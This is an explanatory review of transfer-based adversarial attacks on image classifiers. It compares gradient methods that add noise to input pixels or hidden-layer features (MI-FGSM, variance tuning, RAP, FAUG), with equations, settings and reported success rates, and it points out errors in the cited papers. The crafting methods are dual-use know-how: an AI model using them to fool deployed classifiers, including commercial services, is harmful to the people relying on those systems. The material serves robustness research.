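# Adding noise to hidden features or to the input image when crafting transferable adversarial examples

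## How transfer attacks work and where noise can be added

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly to bother a human viewer, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. The efficient way to find such an alteration is to use the network's gradients, which measure how the output would change if each pixel value changed a little. Computing them requires the network itself, which someone attacking a commercial service does not have. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the picture on a different network that they do have and hopes that both networks make the same mistake.

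An adversarial image crafted on one network often fools another, though far from always, and many papers study how to raise the success rate. One family of methods adds random noise during crafting, either to the pixels or to the activations, the intermediate values a network computes between the image and the label.

### The attacker, the budget and the score

The surrogate is the network that the attacker has full access to, usually a publicly available one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The victim is the network they want to fool. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of a system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, so a transfer attack is white-box towards the surrogate and black-box towards the victim. The attacker sends the victim only the finished image, whereas other black-box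 attackers send it hundreds of trial images and learn from its outputs.

Transfer attacks can fool commercial systems, though the threat is easy to overstate. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) submitted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier they knew nothing about. They had crafted 100 of these images on a single public network to imitate a chosen wrong class, and 57 received labels unrelated to their true content, by the researchers' own judgement. Real attackers may not use transfer attacks. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages where researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 doubtful samples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

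The pixel budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. Most experiments set it to 16/255, meaning 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range. The attack may change every pixel value by up to this amount at once.

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial images, crafted on the surrogate, that a victim misclassifies. Papers often call it the attack success rate, and Liu and colleagues report its complement, the victim's accuracy on the adversarial images. Images that the victim misclassifies even without an attack would inflate the rate, so careful experiments start with images that all the networks classify correctly. Most attacks in this literature are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. Targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, are much harder to transfer. When Liu and colleagues used a single surrogate,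 at most 4% of the images produced the intended label on another network.

### The attack, one iteration at a time

Write $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its true label, $x^*$ for the adversarial image and $f$ for the surrogate. A loss function $J$, normally cross-entropy, grows as the surrogate gives the true label less probability. The attacker wants

$$\max_{x^*} \; J(f(x^*), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon ,$$

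where the constraint is the pixel budget. The victim appears nowhere in the formula. Whatever makes the image transfer has to come from the way the attacker solves a problem about the surrogate alone.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves it crudely, in one step: compute the gradient once and move every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Its iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $T$ smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. MI-FGSM adds momentum to the iterations. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced it and won both attack contests at the NIPS 2017 competition with it, and it is still the default base on which researchers build other transfer methods. Its update is

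$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}),$$

starting from $x_0 = x$ and $g_0 = 0$. The common settings are ten iterations, α = 1.6/255 and μ = 1.0.

In each iteration, the attacker runs the current image through the surrogate to compute the loss (the forward pass), then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value (the backward pass). The attacker divides this gradient by the sum of its absolute values and adds the result to a running total $g$. Raw gradients vary greatly in size between iterations, so without this normalisation a single large one would dominate the total. With μ = 1.0, earlier gradients do not decay, so $g$ is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far and has the same sign as their average. Finally, the attacker moves each pixel value up or down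 by α, according to the sign of its entry in $g$.

Suppose the normalised gradients for one pixel value over three iterations are +3, −1 and −1, in some small unit. I-FGSM steps up, down and down, and finishes one step below where it started. MI-FGSM's running totals are +3, +2 and +1, so it steps up three times.

The budget holds in one of two ways. If α equals ε/T, ten steps of 1.6 cannot add up to more than 16, and, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes for I-FGSM, no further precaution is necessary. With larger steps the attacker has to clip, which means pulling any value that has strayed too far back to the edge of the budget. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*, who add noise to hidden activations, take ten steps of 2/255 and so need the clip. (Their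 printed algorithm has the clipping bounds interchanged and, taken literally, would turn every picture black. They plainly intend the ordinary operation.)

### Why a close fit to the surrogate transfers badly

More optimisation on the surrogate does not bring more transfer. Dong and colleagues crafted images on Inception v3, a convolutional network, and tried them on three others, with these success rates in per cent:

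| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

I-FGSM always fools the surrogate but transfers worse than single-step FGSM. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of iterations from one to ten, I-FGSM's transfer rate gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They compare crafting an image to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data and the victim as new data. An image can therefore overfit the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training set.

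The geometry of the networks' decision boundaries helps show what an attack can overfit to. Liu and colleagues plotted the region around a photograph of an anemone fish in which each of five networks still gives the right label. The plot shows a plane through pixel space, spanned by one network's gradient and a random direction. The edges of the five regions, which are the decision boundaries, lined up well. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) similarly reports that the boundaries of two models lie closer to each other than to the data points, so an image that has crossed one boundary has probably crossed the other. Yet Liu and colleagues also found that the five networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to one another, so the steepest direction toward the boundary is very different for each network.

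An attacker who closely follows the surrogate's gradient is therefore following a direction largely specific to the surrogate. In the same slice, VGG-16 had a small pocket of wrong answers inside its correct region that none of the other four networks shared, so an image that settles there fools only VGG-16. Dong and colleagues base their explanation on such pockets, arguing that greedy iteration falls into them and momentum carries the image past. The evidence for the pockets is thin, since it comes from one slice through one photograph. Dong and colleagues also found that successive updates point in more similar directions under MI-FGSM, but they concede that steadier steps may simply leave the pixels further from where they began. In the example above, I-FGSM ended one step from the start and MI-FGSM ended three steps away, so MI-FGSM used more of the ε that both attacks are allowed.

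*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on the attacker's expected loss over a population of victim models. The bound is lower when the attack succeeds on the surrogates, when the loss around the image is flat (small changes do not undo the attack), and when the surrogates and victims have similar weaknesses. I-FGSM optimizes only the first of these. Because the result is an upper bound, it gives conditions under which transfer should be good, but it does not prove that an image must fail to transfer if the loss around it is sharp.

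Similarity between surrogate and victim is the hardest of these factors to judge in advance. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer within families, for instance from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201, even for perturbations closely tied to the surrogate. Family mattered less in the older experiments of Liu and colleagues. Images crafted on VGG-16 reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 17%, about as low as the 18% and 21% for images crafted on larger ResNets. A transfer rate therefore describes a particular pair of networks, and an average over victims depends on which victims are included.

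If the attacker adds a little random noise to the computation before taking each gradient, the components that depend on fine details of the surrogate should change from draw to draw and partly cancel in the running total, while components that persist despite the noise should accumulate. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain their method in much the same way, saying that noise makes the gradients more diverse and so reduces overfitting.

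### Four things called noise

To say where the disturbance goes, it helps to cut the surrogate in two at some layer $l$:

$$f(x) = R_l(F_l(x)).$$

Splitting the network at layer $l$ gives a front part $F_l$, which maps the image to the activations at that layer, and a remainder $R_l$, which maps those activations to the output. Papers use "noise" for at least four different things, and this split distinguishes them.

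The adversarial perturbation $\delta = x^* - x$ is the change to the pixels that remains in the finished image. It is the only one of the four that reaches the victim model. It often looks like random static, but the attacker computes it. Liu and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to their test images fooled the networks far less often than adding perturbations made from gradients.

Pixel noise is a random array $\eta$ that the attacker adds to the current image $x_t$ for one gradient computation. The attacker computes the gradient of $J(R_l(F_l(x_t + \eta)), y)$, discards $\eta$, and applies the step to $x_t$ itself.

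Feature noise is a random array added at layer $l$, the injection layer. The gradient comes from

$$J(R_l(F_l(x_t) + \eta), y),$$

and η again goes in the bin. In both cases the noise strength σ is the standard deviation of the random values. Pixel noise is the special case in which the injection layer is the input.

In feature displacement, the attacker chooses a direction in which to move the activations at layer $l$, then looks for pixel changes within the budget that move $F_l(x^*)$ that way. The direction need not be random. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the Intermediate Level Attack starts from the perturbation that a basic attack has found and enlarges its effect on the features, because a larger change to the pixels would be visible.

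Neither pixel noise nor feature noise remains in the finished image. The update only moves each pixel value up or down by α, then clips it where the steps require, so the image stays within the same budget whichever kind of noise the attacker used and however large σ was. In a given iteration, the noise can at most flip a pixel value's step from +1.6 to −1.6 or the reverse. It also enters the running total and can flip later steps, which are subject to the same limit.

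Feature noise and pixel noise still affect the gradient differently. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is the sensitivity of the loss to the activations at layer $l$ multiplied by the sensitivity of those activations to the pixels. Feature noise changes only the first factor, because the front part of the network still runs on the undisturbed image, while pixel noise changes both. The activations under pixel noise always come from some array of pixels, but feature noise can push them to values that no image within the budget produces. A layer's reachable features are the activations that images within the budget can produce there.

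### The networks in outline

Convolutional networks are one of the two kinds of network that make up most surrogates and victims in these experiments. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. Successive groups of layers, called stages, produce more channels of smaller size. ResNet-50, the most common surrogate here, takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. Its first convolution produces 64 channels of 112 × 112, a pooling layer halves their height and width, and four stages lead to 2,048 channels of 7 × 7. The network averages each channel and turns the averages into label scores.

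A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16 makes 196 tokens of 768 numbers each from patches 16 pixels wide, and adds one more token that is used to predict the label. The tokens pass through twelve blocks, each with two parts. The first part, attention, gives every token a weighted mixture of information from all the others, with weights computed from the tokens. The second part is a small network that processes each token separately. A residual connection adds each part's input to its output, as in ResNets, so noise added before a block travels both through the block and around it. Before each part, layer normalisation rescales each token to a standard mean and spread, which limits the size of the values but doesn't remove the noise. Some networks are hybrids. Visformer, which often appears alongside ResNet-50,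 uses convolutions in its early layers and attention later.

The effect of a given σ depends on the layer where the noise is added. Activations differ in typical size from layer to layer, so noise that is negligible at one layer may overwhelm the signal at another. The number of values receiving noise also differs, from 802,816 after ResNet-50's first convolution to 100,352 at the end of its last stage.

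## Random noise on the pixels

A network's loss can rise steadily across a region of pixel space and still have small ripples. The gradient at one point gives the slope of the ripple there. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) suspected that the ripples are specific to each network, and that accurate networks share the broad slope because they all approximate the same true class boundaries. An attacker can estimate the broad slope by adding pixel noise to several copies of the image and averaging the gradients.

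### The gradient of a smoothed loss

Fix the true label and write $J(x)$ for the surrogate's loss on image $x$. Let $\xi$ be Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every pixel value with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let $\varphi_\sigma$ be its density. The smoothed loss is the average loss over all noisy copies of the image:

$$J_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[J(x+\xi)] = \int J(x+\xi)\,\varphi_\sigma(\xi)\,d\xi .$$

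The density does not depend on $x$, so differentiating with respect to $x$ affects only the loss inside the integral:

$$\nabla J_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla J(x+\xi)] .$$

The loss has no gradient at its kinks, but a randomly perturbed copy of the image has zero probability of landing exactly on one. The average gradient over noisy copies is therefore the gradient of a smoother function, the loss averaged over the noise. An attacker who averages the gradients from a finite number of copies follows the gradient of this smoother function, up to sampling error.

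Suppose the loss as a function of one pixel's value contains a wave of length λ. Smoothing multiplies the wave's slope by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$. With σ = 15 on the 0 to 255 scale, a wave 30 levels long keeps less than 1% of its slope, while a wave 200 levels long keeps 89%.

This helps transfer only if networks share the long waves. To test that, Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's (1 means parallel, 0 perpendicular) on 5,000 ImageNet images, for one pair of closely related networks and one pair of unrelated ones. Averaging over noisy copies increased the similarity, and using more copies increased it further. For a single photograph, they also split ResNet-34's gradient into the smoothed gradient and a remainder perpendicular to it. A small step in either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small step along the smoothed gradient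 also changed DenseNet-121's label, but even a large step along the remainder did not.

### How noise strength limits the gradient's rate of change

Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, a study of 46 image augmentations in transfer attacks, prove that Gaussian noise limits how fast the averaged gradient can change from one point to the next. Their condition is that the loss is Lipschitz with some constant $L$, so that moving the image by a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $Ld$. The raw gradient of such a loss is never longer than $L$, but it can still jump. Write $G_\sigma = \nabla J_\sigma$ and take a direction $u$ of length 1. Moving the derivative onto the Gaussian density gives

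$$\left\| \partial_u G_\sigma(x) \right\| = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left\|\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot\xi)\,\nabla J(x+\xi)\big] \right\| \le \frac{L}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}|u\cdot\xi| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{L}{\sigma},$$

because $u\cdot\xi$ is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Doubling the noise halves the bound. Yun and colleagues print the theorem with σ² in the denominator, but the last integral in their proof equals σ² where they write σ, and correcting it leaves a single σ. The two versions agree at σ = 1. For stronger noise the printed one is false, since the V-shaped loss $L|x|$ reaches the corrected bound at its tip.

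The theorem assumes an exact average over unclipped noise of equal strength in every pixel value, and it applies only to the surrogate. Unlimited noise would make the gradient perfectly smooth but useless, so evidence linking smoothness to transfer has to come from experiments. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Yun and colleagues measured how similar consecutive gradients were during various attacks, and transfer rates tended to rise with similarity. However, the attack that included Gaussian noise had the most similar gradients but transferred slightly worse than one of their combinations without it. They conclude that smoothness may not be the only factor.

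### The variance-reduced attack

Wu and colleagues put the averaged gradient into I-FGSM and call the result the variance-reduced attack:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla J(x_t+\xi_i), \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(G_t)\big).$$

They use m = 20 copies per step with σ = 15 and take five steps, which makes 100 gradients per image. To keep the comparison fair, they also gave plain I-FGSM 100 gradients, in 100 smaller steps. With a pixel budget of 15/255, the transfer rates in per cent included these:

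| Surrogate | Victim | I-FGSM | Variance-reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 42.9 | 72.6 |
| VGG-13 | ResNet-152 | 14.3 | 33.5 |
| VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6 | 96.4 |

Using 100 steps probably did not weaken the I-FGSM baseline, even though Dong and colleagues found that I-FGSM transfers worse with more iterations. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, I-FGSM reached 62.2% with 100 steps and 58.7% with five steps in a separate experiment. The variance-reduced attack also beat I-FGSM with momentum by 7 to 16 percentage points, and adding momentum to the variance-reduced attack raised transfer further. In that comparison, however, the momentum baseline had only five gradients per image.

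Adding noise does not improve transfer from a poor surrogate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Wu and colleagues crafted adversarial images in a single step on LeNet, an old and simple network with 76.9% accuracy. The images transferred to ResNet-20 at a rate of 29.0% without noise and 28.7% with it. When they crafted images on ResNet-20 and tested them on a DenseNet, noise raised the rate from 71.6% to 90.0%.

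### Variance tuning

VMI-FGSM, which Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, built on MI-FGSM, uses the noisy copies less directly. The attacker computes a correction from the neighbourhood of the previous image,

$$v_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla J(x_{t-1}+r_i) - \nabla J(x_{t-1}),$$

and then runs MI-FGSM with $\nabla J(x_t) + v_t$ in place of the gradient. The noise $r_i$ is uniform between −1.5ε and +1.5ε, and N is 20. Wang and He call $v_t$ the gradient variance, although it is a difference between two gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense.

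Rearranging the sum shows what the attack follows:

$$\nabla J(x_t) + v_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla J(x_{t-1}+r_i) + \big[\nabla J(x_t) - \nabla J(x_{t-1})\big].$$

If the gradient hardly changes between steps, the bracketed term is close to zero and the attacker follows the previous step's averaged gradient. A sharp change enters the update unsmoothed, so VMI-FGSM smooths the gradient only partially. Its first step is plain MI-FGSM because there is no previous neighbourhood to average over.

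With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Wang and He raised MI-FGSM's transfer rate from 43.6% to 71.7% on Inception v4 and from 35.7% to 60.2% on ResNet-101. Against a version of Inception v3 trained on adversarial images, the rate rose from 13.1% to 32.8%. But each step of their attack computes 21 gradients, while MI-FGSM computes one, so the two attacks were not compared at equal computation.

Running MI-FGSM for longer probably wouldn't make it match VMI-FGSM. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) varied the settings of both attacks, including the number of iterations up to 20, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. MI-FGSM averaged 55.6% at the usual settings and 56.7% at its best, while VMI-FGSM went from 69.5% to 73.8% and kept improving with more iterations. This isn't a strict test, because 20 iterations of MI-FGSM still use far fewer gradients than VMI-FGSM's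 210.

### The worst case nearby

Random copies mostly miss the directions in which an attack is most fragile. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, look for those directions on purpose. For an untargeted attack, their problem is

$$\max_{\|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\epsilon_n} J(x^*+n).$$

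The inner minimum is over a shift $n$ that does the most to restore the correct label, hence the "reverse" in reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP). At each iteration the attacker starts from $n = 0$ and repeats

$$n \leftarrow n - \alpha_n\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(x_t+n)\big),$$

then takes the gradient at $x_t + n$, discards $n$ and updates $x_t$. Unlike pixel noise, the shift is not random.

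Qin and colleagues usually set $\epsilon_n$ to 16/255 and $\alpha_n$ to 2/255, so each of the 400 iterations takes eight gradients for the shift and a ninth for the update. RAP starts more slowly than the attacks it is built on, so they also tried leaving it out of the first 100 iterations. This cuts the total from 3,600 gradients to 2,800, compared with 400 for the baseline attacks.

RAP raised the transfer rate of I-FGSM by an average of 9.6 percentage points and that of MI-FGSM by 16.3 across twelve pairs of surrogate and victim models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the victim, it raised MI-FGSM's rate from 50.3% to 75.9%. But I-FGSM's rate fell from 53.7% to 53.0% when the attack transferred from VGG-16 to ResNet-50.

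Qin and colleagues also compared RAP with variance tuning, adding each to MI-FGSM with random resizing and translation. From VGG-16 to Inception v3, the attack success rate was 56.8% for the baseline, 76.5% with variance tuning and 81.4% with RAP and its late start. If they kept to Wang and He's 20 samples, variance tuning used 8,400 gradients per image, three times as many as RAP. Searching deliberately for the worst neighbour, as RAP does, seems to use computation better, at least over long runs.

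### What limits pixel noise

Strong noise flattens the broad slope along with the ripples. In the earlier example, the 200-level wave keeps 89% of its slope at σ = 15 but only 17% at σ = 60. Wu and colleagues found that the best strength was about 15 with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and 20 with DenseNet-161. Wang and He found that transfer peaked at ±1.5ε against ordinary victims but was still rising there against adversarially trained ones. With ε = 16/255, their uniform noise spans ±24 levels and has a standard deviation of 24/√3, or about 13.9. This is close to the 15 that Wu and colleagues found best for ResNet-18 with a different kind of noise.

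If the noise is too strong, the surrogate no longer classifies the image correctly, and its gradient is a poor guide to the original. Yun and colleagues saw this when they applied several augmentations to the same copy of an image instead of to separate copies. Inception v3's accuracy on the augmented clean images fell from 82.4% to 21.0%, and average transfer fell from 88.9% to 26.1%. Their mixture included much more than pixel noise, but too much noise would destroy image content in the same way.

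Adding more copies helps less after the first few dozen. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many gradients, and Wang and He saw only slow gains beyond 20 copies. Yun and colleagues measured 0.72 seconds per image for an attack with five copies per iteration, and 11.29 seconds for one with 105 copies that combined variance tuning with other augmentations. Yun, Qin and their colleagues consider the computing time a minor concern because the attacker crafts the images offline.

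An attacker can also use one noisy copy per iteration, take more iterations and rely on momentum for the averaging. Yun and colleagues tested one such attack, which combined uniform noise with dropped patches, resizing and translation. Its 100 iterations took 1.65 seconds. Compared with the 105-copy attack, it transferred slightly better to ordinary victims (85.0% against 82.9%) and much worse to adversarially trained ones (65.4% against 82.5%). The two attacks differ in too many other ways to attribute either result to the difference in sampling.

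Pixel values must also lie between 0 and 255, and noise can push them outside this range. Neither the variance-reduced attack nor VMI-FGSM, as published, clips the noisy copies, so the surrogate sometimes processes values no picture contains. Clipping the copies would prevent this but bias the noise. For a black pixel value, half of the Gaussian draws would have no effect and the other half would brighten it, so at σ = 15 the value would be about six levels too bright on average. The averaged gradient would no longer be the gradient of $J_\sigma$.

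Uniform noise is bounded. In VMI-FGSM, it changes each pixel value by at most 24 levels. Since the current image can already differ from the clean one by up to 16 levels, a noisy copy can differ from the clean image by at most 40 levels at any value. Gaussian noise is unbounded unless the attacker clips it. At σ = 15, about 11% of values change by more than 24 levels, and about 400 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image change by more than 45. The two kinds of noise differ less in their overall size. Because the noise has so many independent values, its Euclidean length hardly varies between draws, and for both kinds it is close to σ√150,528, or about 388σ.

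Uniform noise also smooths the gradient. If the noise on each pixel value ranges from $-a$ to $a$, the averaged gradient's rate of change along one pixel value is the average difference between gradients at points $2a$ apart along that value, divided by $2a$. No gradient is longer than $L$, so the difference is at most $2L$ long and the rate is at most $L/a$.

### Later ways of choosing the neighbours

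Later attacks have changed where the attacker takes samples and how the samples are used. Zhang and colleagues take some before the attack begins, accumulating momentum from five random points within ε of the clean image. This raised MI-FGSM's average success rate from 55.6% to 64.4% and VMI-FGSM's from 69.5% to 78.1%, so noise at the start helped even when the attack already used noise during its iterations.

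At the CVPR conference in 2026, Mi, Zhong and Li, in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation*, replaced the uniform noise altogether. They average the gradient over

$$x + \beta\,(M_i \odot \delta_t), \qquad i = 1,\dots,N,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the current adversarial perturbation, β is a scaling factor and $M_i$ is a random mask that sets each entry to zero with probability p. A pixel value that the attack has not changed receives no disturbance, while one that it has changed by δ switches between its clean value and a shift of βδ. The copies thus spread out along the perturbation itself and never stray more than βε from the clean image. They are also off-centre in general, since their mean is $x + \beta(1-p)\delta_t$ and not the current image. At the first step there is no perturbation to mask, so Mi and colleagues compute a temporary one to obtain the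 first gradient.

Mi and colleagues compared their masked perturbation attack with GRA and PGN, which, like VMI-FGSM, sample uniformly around the current image. GRA uses the neighbours' gradients to correct the update, and PGN uses them to find flat regions of the loss. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average transfer rate over ten other networks, six of them vision transformers or hybrids, was 68.4% for GRA, 75.0% for PGN and 78.5% for the masked perturbation attack. Some of that lead may come from the attack's special first step, but they report that transfer also improved when they added their sampling to existing attacks.

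## The FAUG experiments with noise at a single hidden layer

FAUG (feature augmentation), an attack by Wang and colleagues, computes one gradient per step, as plain MI-FGSM does, while most of the pixel-noise attacks above compute many. At each step, it adds fresh Gaussian noise to the features at one layer of the surrogate, with mean zero and an independent value for every activation, and uses the resulting gradient in the usual MI-FGSM update. FAUG relies on momentum to combine noisy gradients across steps and never averages several at the same image. The first step therefore uses a single draw, and the tenth uses the sum of ten gradients taken at ten slightly different images.

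Wang and colleagues add the noise inside the network's forward pass, so any gradient-based attack can run on the altered network without modification. Their pseudocode for ResNet-50 adds the noise after the first convolution and then applies max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Between these steps, the standard ResNet-50 also applies a normalisation and a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The pseudocode omits both, so it doesn't specify whether the noise is added before or after the ReLU. If it is added after, it can make activations negative, which no input image could do.

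### The gain over MI-FGSM

The experiments use eight ImageNet classifiers. Each serves as the surrogate in turn, with the other seven as victims. Four are convolutional networks, three are vision transformers (ViT-B/16, PiT-B and Swin-B), and one is the hybrid Visformer-S. The images are the 1,000 from the NIPS 2017 attack competition, resized to 224 × 224. The pixel budget, the number of steps and μ have their usual values.

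Wang and colleagues chose a layer and a noise strength separately for each surrogate. These are the choices, with the transfer rates in per cent averaged over the seven victims:

| Surrogate | Injection layer | σ | MI-FGSM | FAUG | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | first convolution | 0.3 | 55.57 | 61.64 | 6.07 |
| DenseNet-121 | first layer | 0.3 | 57.71 | 67.51 | 9.80 |
| VGG-19 | first layer | 0.25 | 44.06 | 55.14 | 11.08 |
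| ResNeXt-50 | first convolution | 0.3 | 51.84 | 59.19 | 7.35 |
| Visformer-S | first block of the last stage | 0.2 | 63.79 | 71.06 | 7.27 |
| PiT-B | first block of the second stage | 0.3 | 57.70 | 63.00 | 5.30 |
| ViT-B/16 | sixth of twelve blocks | 0.8 | 45.19 | 47.94 | 2.75 |
| Swin-B | first block | 0.6 | 43.27 | 54.16 | 10.89 |

FAUG beat MI-FGSM for all 56 pairs of surrogate and victim, by an average of about 7.6 percentage points. The margins ranged from 1.2 points (ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50) to 16.2 (Swin-B to ViT-B/16). The smallest margin amounts to 12 images out of 1,000, and the tables give one figure per setting, so they don't show how much the results vary across repeated draws of the noise. Even so, a gain on all 56 pairs is unlikely to be due to chance.

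With Swin-B as the surrogate, the noise improved transfer by 10.89 points but lowered the attack's success rate on Swin-B itself from 99.8% to 88.4%. The success rate on each of the other seven surrogates stayed at 100%. The Swin-B result matches the overfitting account, which predicts that an image that fits the surrogate less closely will transfer better, but no other surrogate shows both effects.

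In the abstract, Wang and colleagues report a much larger gain of 26.22 points. This is FAUG's lead over TI-FGSM, an attack that blurs the gradient before each step, with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, and it is the largest gap in the main table. With that surrogate, TI-FGSM averaged 41.29%, well below MI-FGSM's 57.71%.

TI-FGSM probably ran without momentum. Wang and colleagues took their baselines from Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, and changed only ε and the number of iterations from the default settings. In the library's current documentation, the default momentum is 1.0 for MI-FGSM but 0 for TI-FGSM and for DI-FGSM, another baseline, which randomly resizes the image. If the version they used had the same defaults, the 26.22 points combine the effects of noise and momentum. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark by a different group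 (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by building such image-transforming attacks on MI-FGSM by default.

NI-FGSM, a variant of MI-FGSM that takes the gradient at a point one step ahead, was the strongest of the five baselines overall. It averaged 54.38% over the eight surrogates, compared with 52.39% for MI-FGSM and 59.96% for FAUG. FAUG had the best average for every surrogate, but several baselines beat it on individual surrogate-target pairs. With Swin-B as the surrogate and PiT-B as the target, for instance, DI-FGSM reached 63.6% and FAUG 56.1%.

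In this experiment, the transformers were harder to fool than the convolutional networks. The four convolutional networks misclassified between 71% and 75% of the images crafted with FAUG, Visformer-S 55%, and the three other transformers between 43% and 46%. Wang and colleagues misread the table as evidence against this. They call Visformer-S the most vulnerable of the eight models and ViT-B/16 the most robust, citing averages of 63.98% and 36.34%, but these are averages over images crafted *on* each model, so they measure how good a surrogate it is.

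### The depth of the noise

For ResNet-50 and Visformer-S, Wang and colleagues kept the noise strength fixed and moved the noise through six layers. The average transfer rates in per cent were:

| Surrogate | No noise | Worst layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.57 | 46.57 (max-pooling) | 61.87 (first convolution) |
| Visformer-S | 63.79 | 37.04 (first block of stage 1) | 74.24 (first block of stage 3) |

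Adding noise at the wrong layer weakens the attack. With ResNet-50, noise after max-pooling lowered the average success rate by nine points compared with no noise. With Visformer-S, noise in the first block lowered it by almost 27 points, leaving the attack well below every baseline in the main table. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 15.3 and 37.2 points between the best and worst layers, so readers who don't look up the no-noise averages could think that noise at the worst layers still helps, only less.

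Depth alone cannot explain how transfer varies across layers. In ResNet-50, the best and worst results of the sweep come from two neighbouring positions, the first convolution and the max-pooling layer almost immediately after it. Transfer then recovers over the next layers and declines again towards the end. In Visformer-S, the worst layer is near the input and the best is in the last of three stages.

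Max pooling may account for part of the drop in ResNet-50. During the backward pass, the gradient flows only through the largest value in each pooling window. Noise can change which value is largest only if it is added before pooling, and the gradient can then reach different pixels in different iterations. This would make the first convolution a better place for noise, but it doesn't explain why noise after pooling should be worse than no noise.

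A more likely cause of the harm is that the same σ affects some layers more than others. Noise with σ = 0.3 could be mild at the first convolution but disruptive after pooling, if the activations there are small or the later layers are sensitive to changes in them. The sweep cannot separate this from an effect of the layer's position, because Wang and colleagues tuned σ only at the layers they had already chosen. As σ approaches zero, FAUG turns into MI-FGSM wherever the noise is added, so weak enough noise at the max-pooling layer would do no noticeable harm and might even help. A fairer sweep would tune σ at each layer or set it as a fraction of that layer's typical activation.

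The σ used in the sweep is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues give it as 3.0, but elsewhere they use 0.3 for ResNet-50 and report exactly the same 61.87% at the first convolution, so 3.0 is almost certainly a misprint. No such simple correction works for Visformer-S. The sweep's 74.24% also appears in the noise-strength test, at σ = 0.2. But the main table and a second sweep in the supplement give 71.06% for the same layer and strength, and the test of noise types gives 70.8%. Each figure is an average over 7,000 combinations of image and victim, so a new draw of the noise should not move it by three points. Even the lowest of these figures is seven points above MI-FGSM.

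The second sweep covers all eight surrogates, each at its own tuned σ. All four convolutional networks did best with noise at the first layer. Swin-B also did best at its first block, and PiT-B early in its second stage. Wang and colleagues conclude that seven of the eight do best with shallow noise, with Visformer-S as the exception. That count includes ViT-B/16, whose best layer is halfway through the network, so six would be fairer. The transfer rate of ViT-B/16 also stayed fairly stable across layers, while that of Visformer-S fluctuated strongly.

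The FAUG paper suggests that Visformer-S behaves differently because transformers cut the image into patches, but Swin-B does this too and does best with noise in the very first block. Visformer-S is the only model that combines a convolutional first stage with later attention. The convolutional stage alone doesn't seem to explain the result, since the pure convolutional networks tolerate early noise well. With only one hybrid among the eight models, the experiment cannot establish why early noise hurts Visformer-S.

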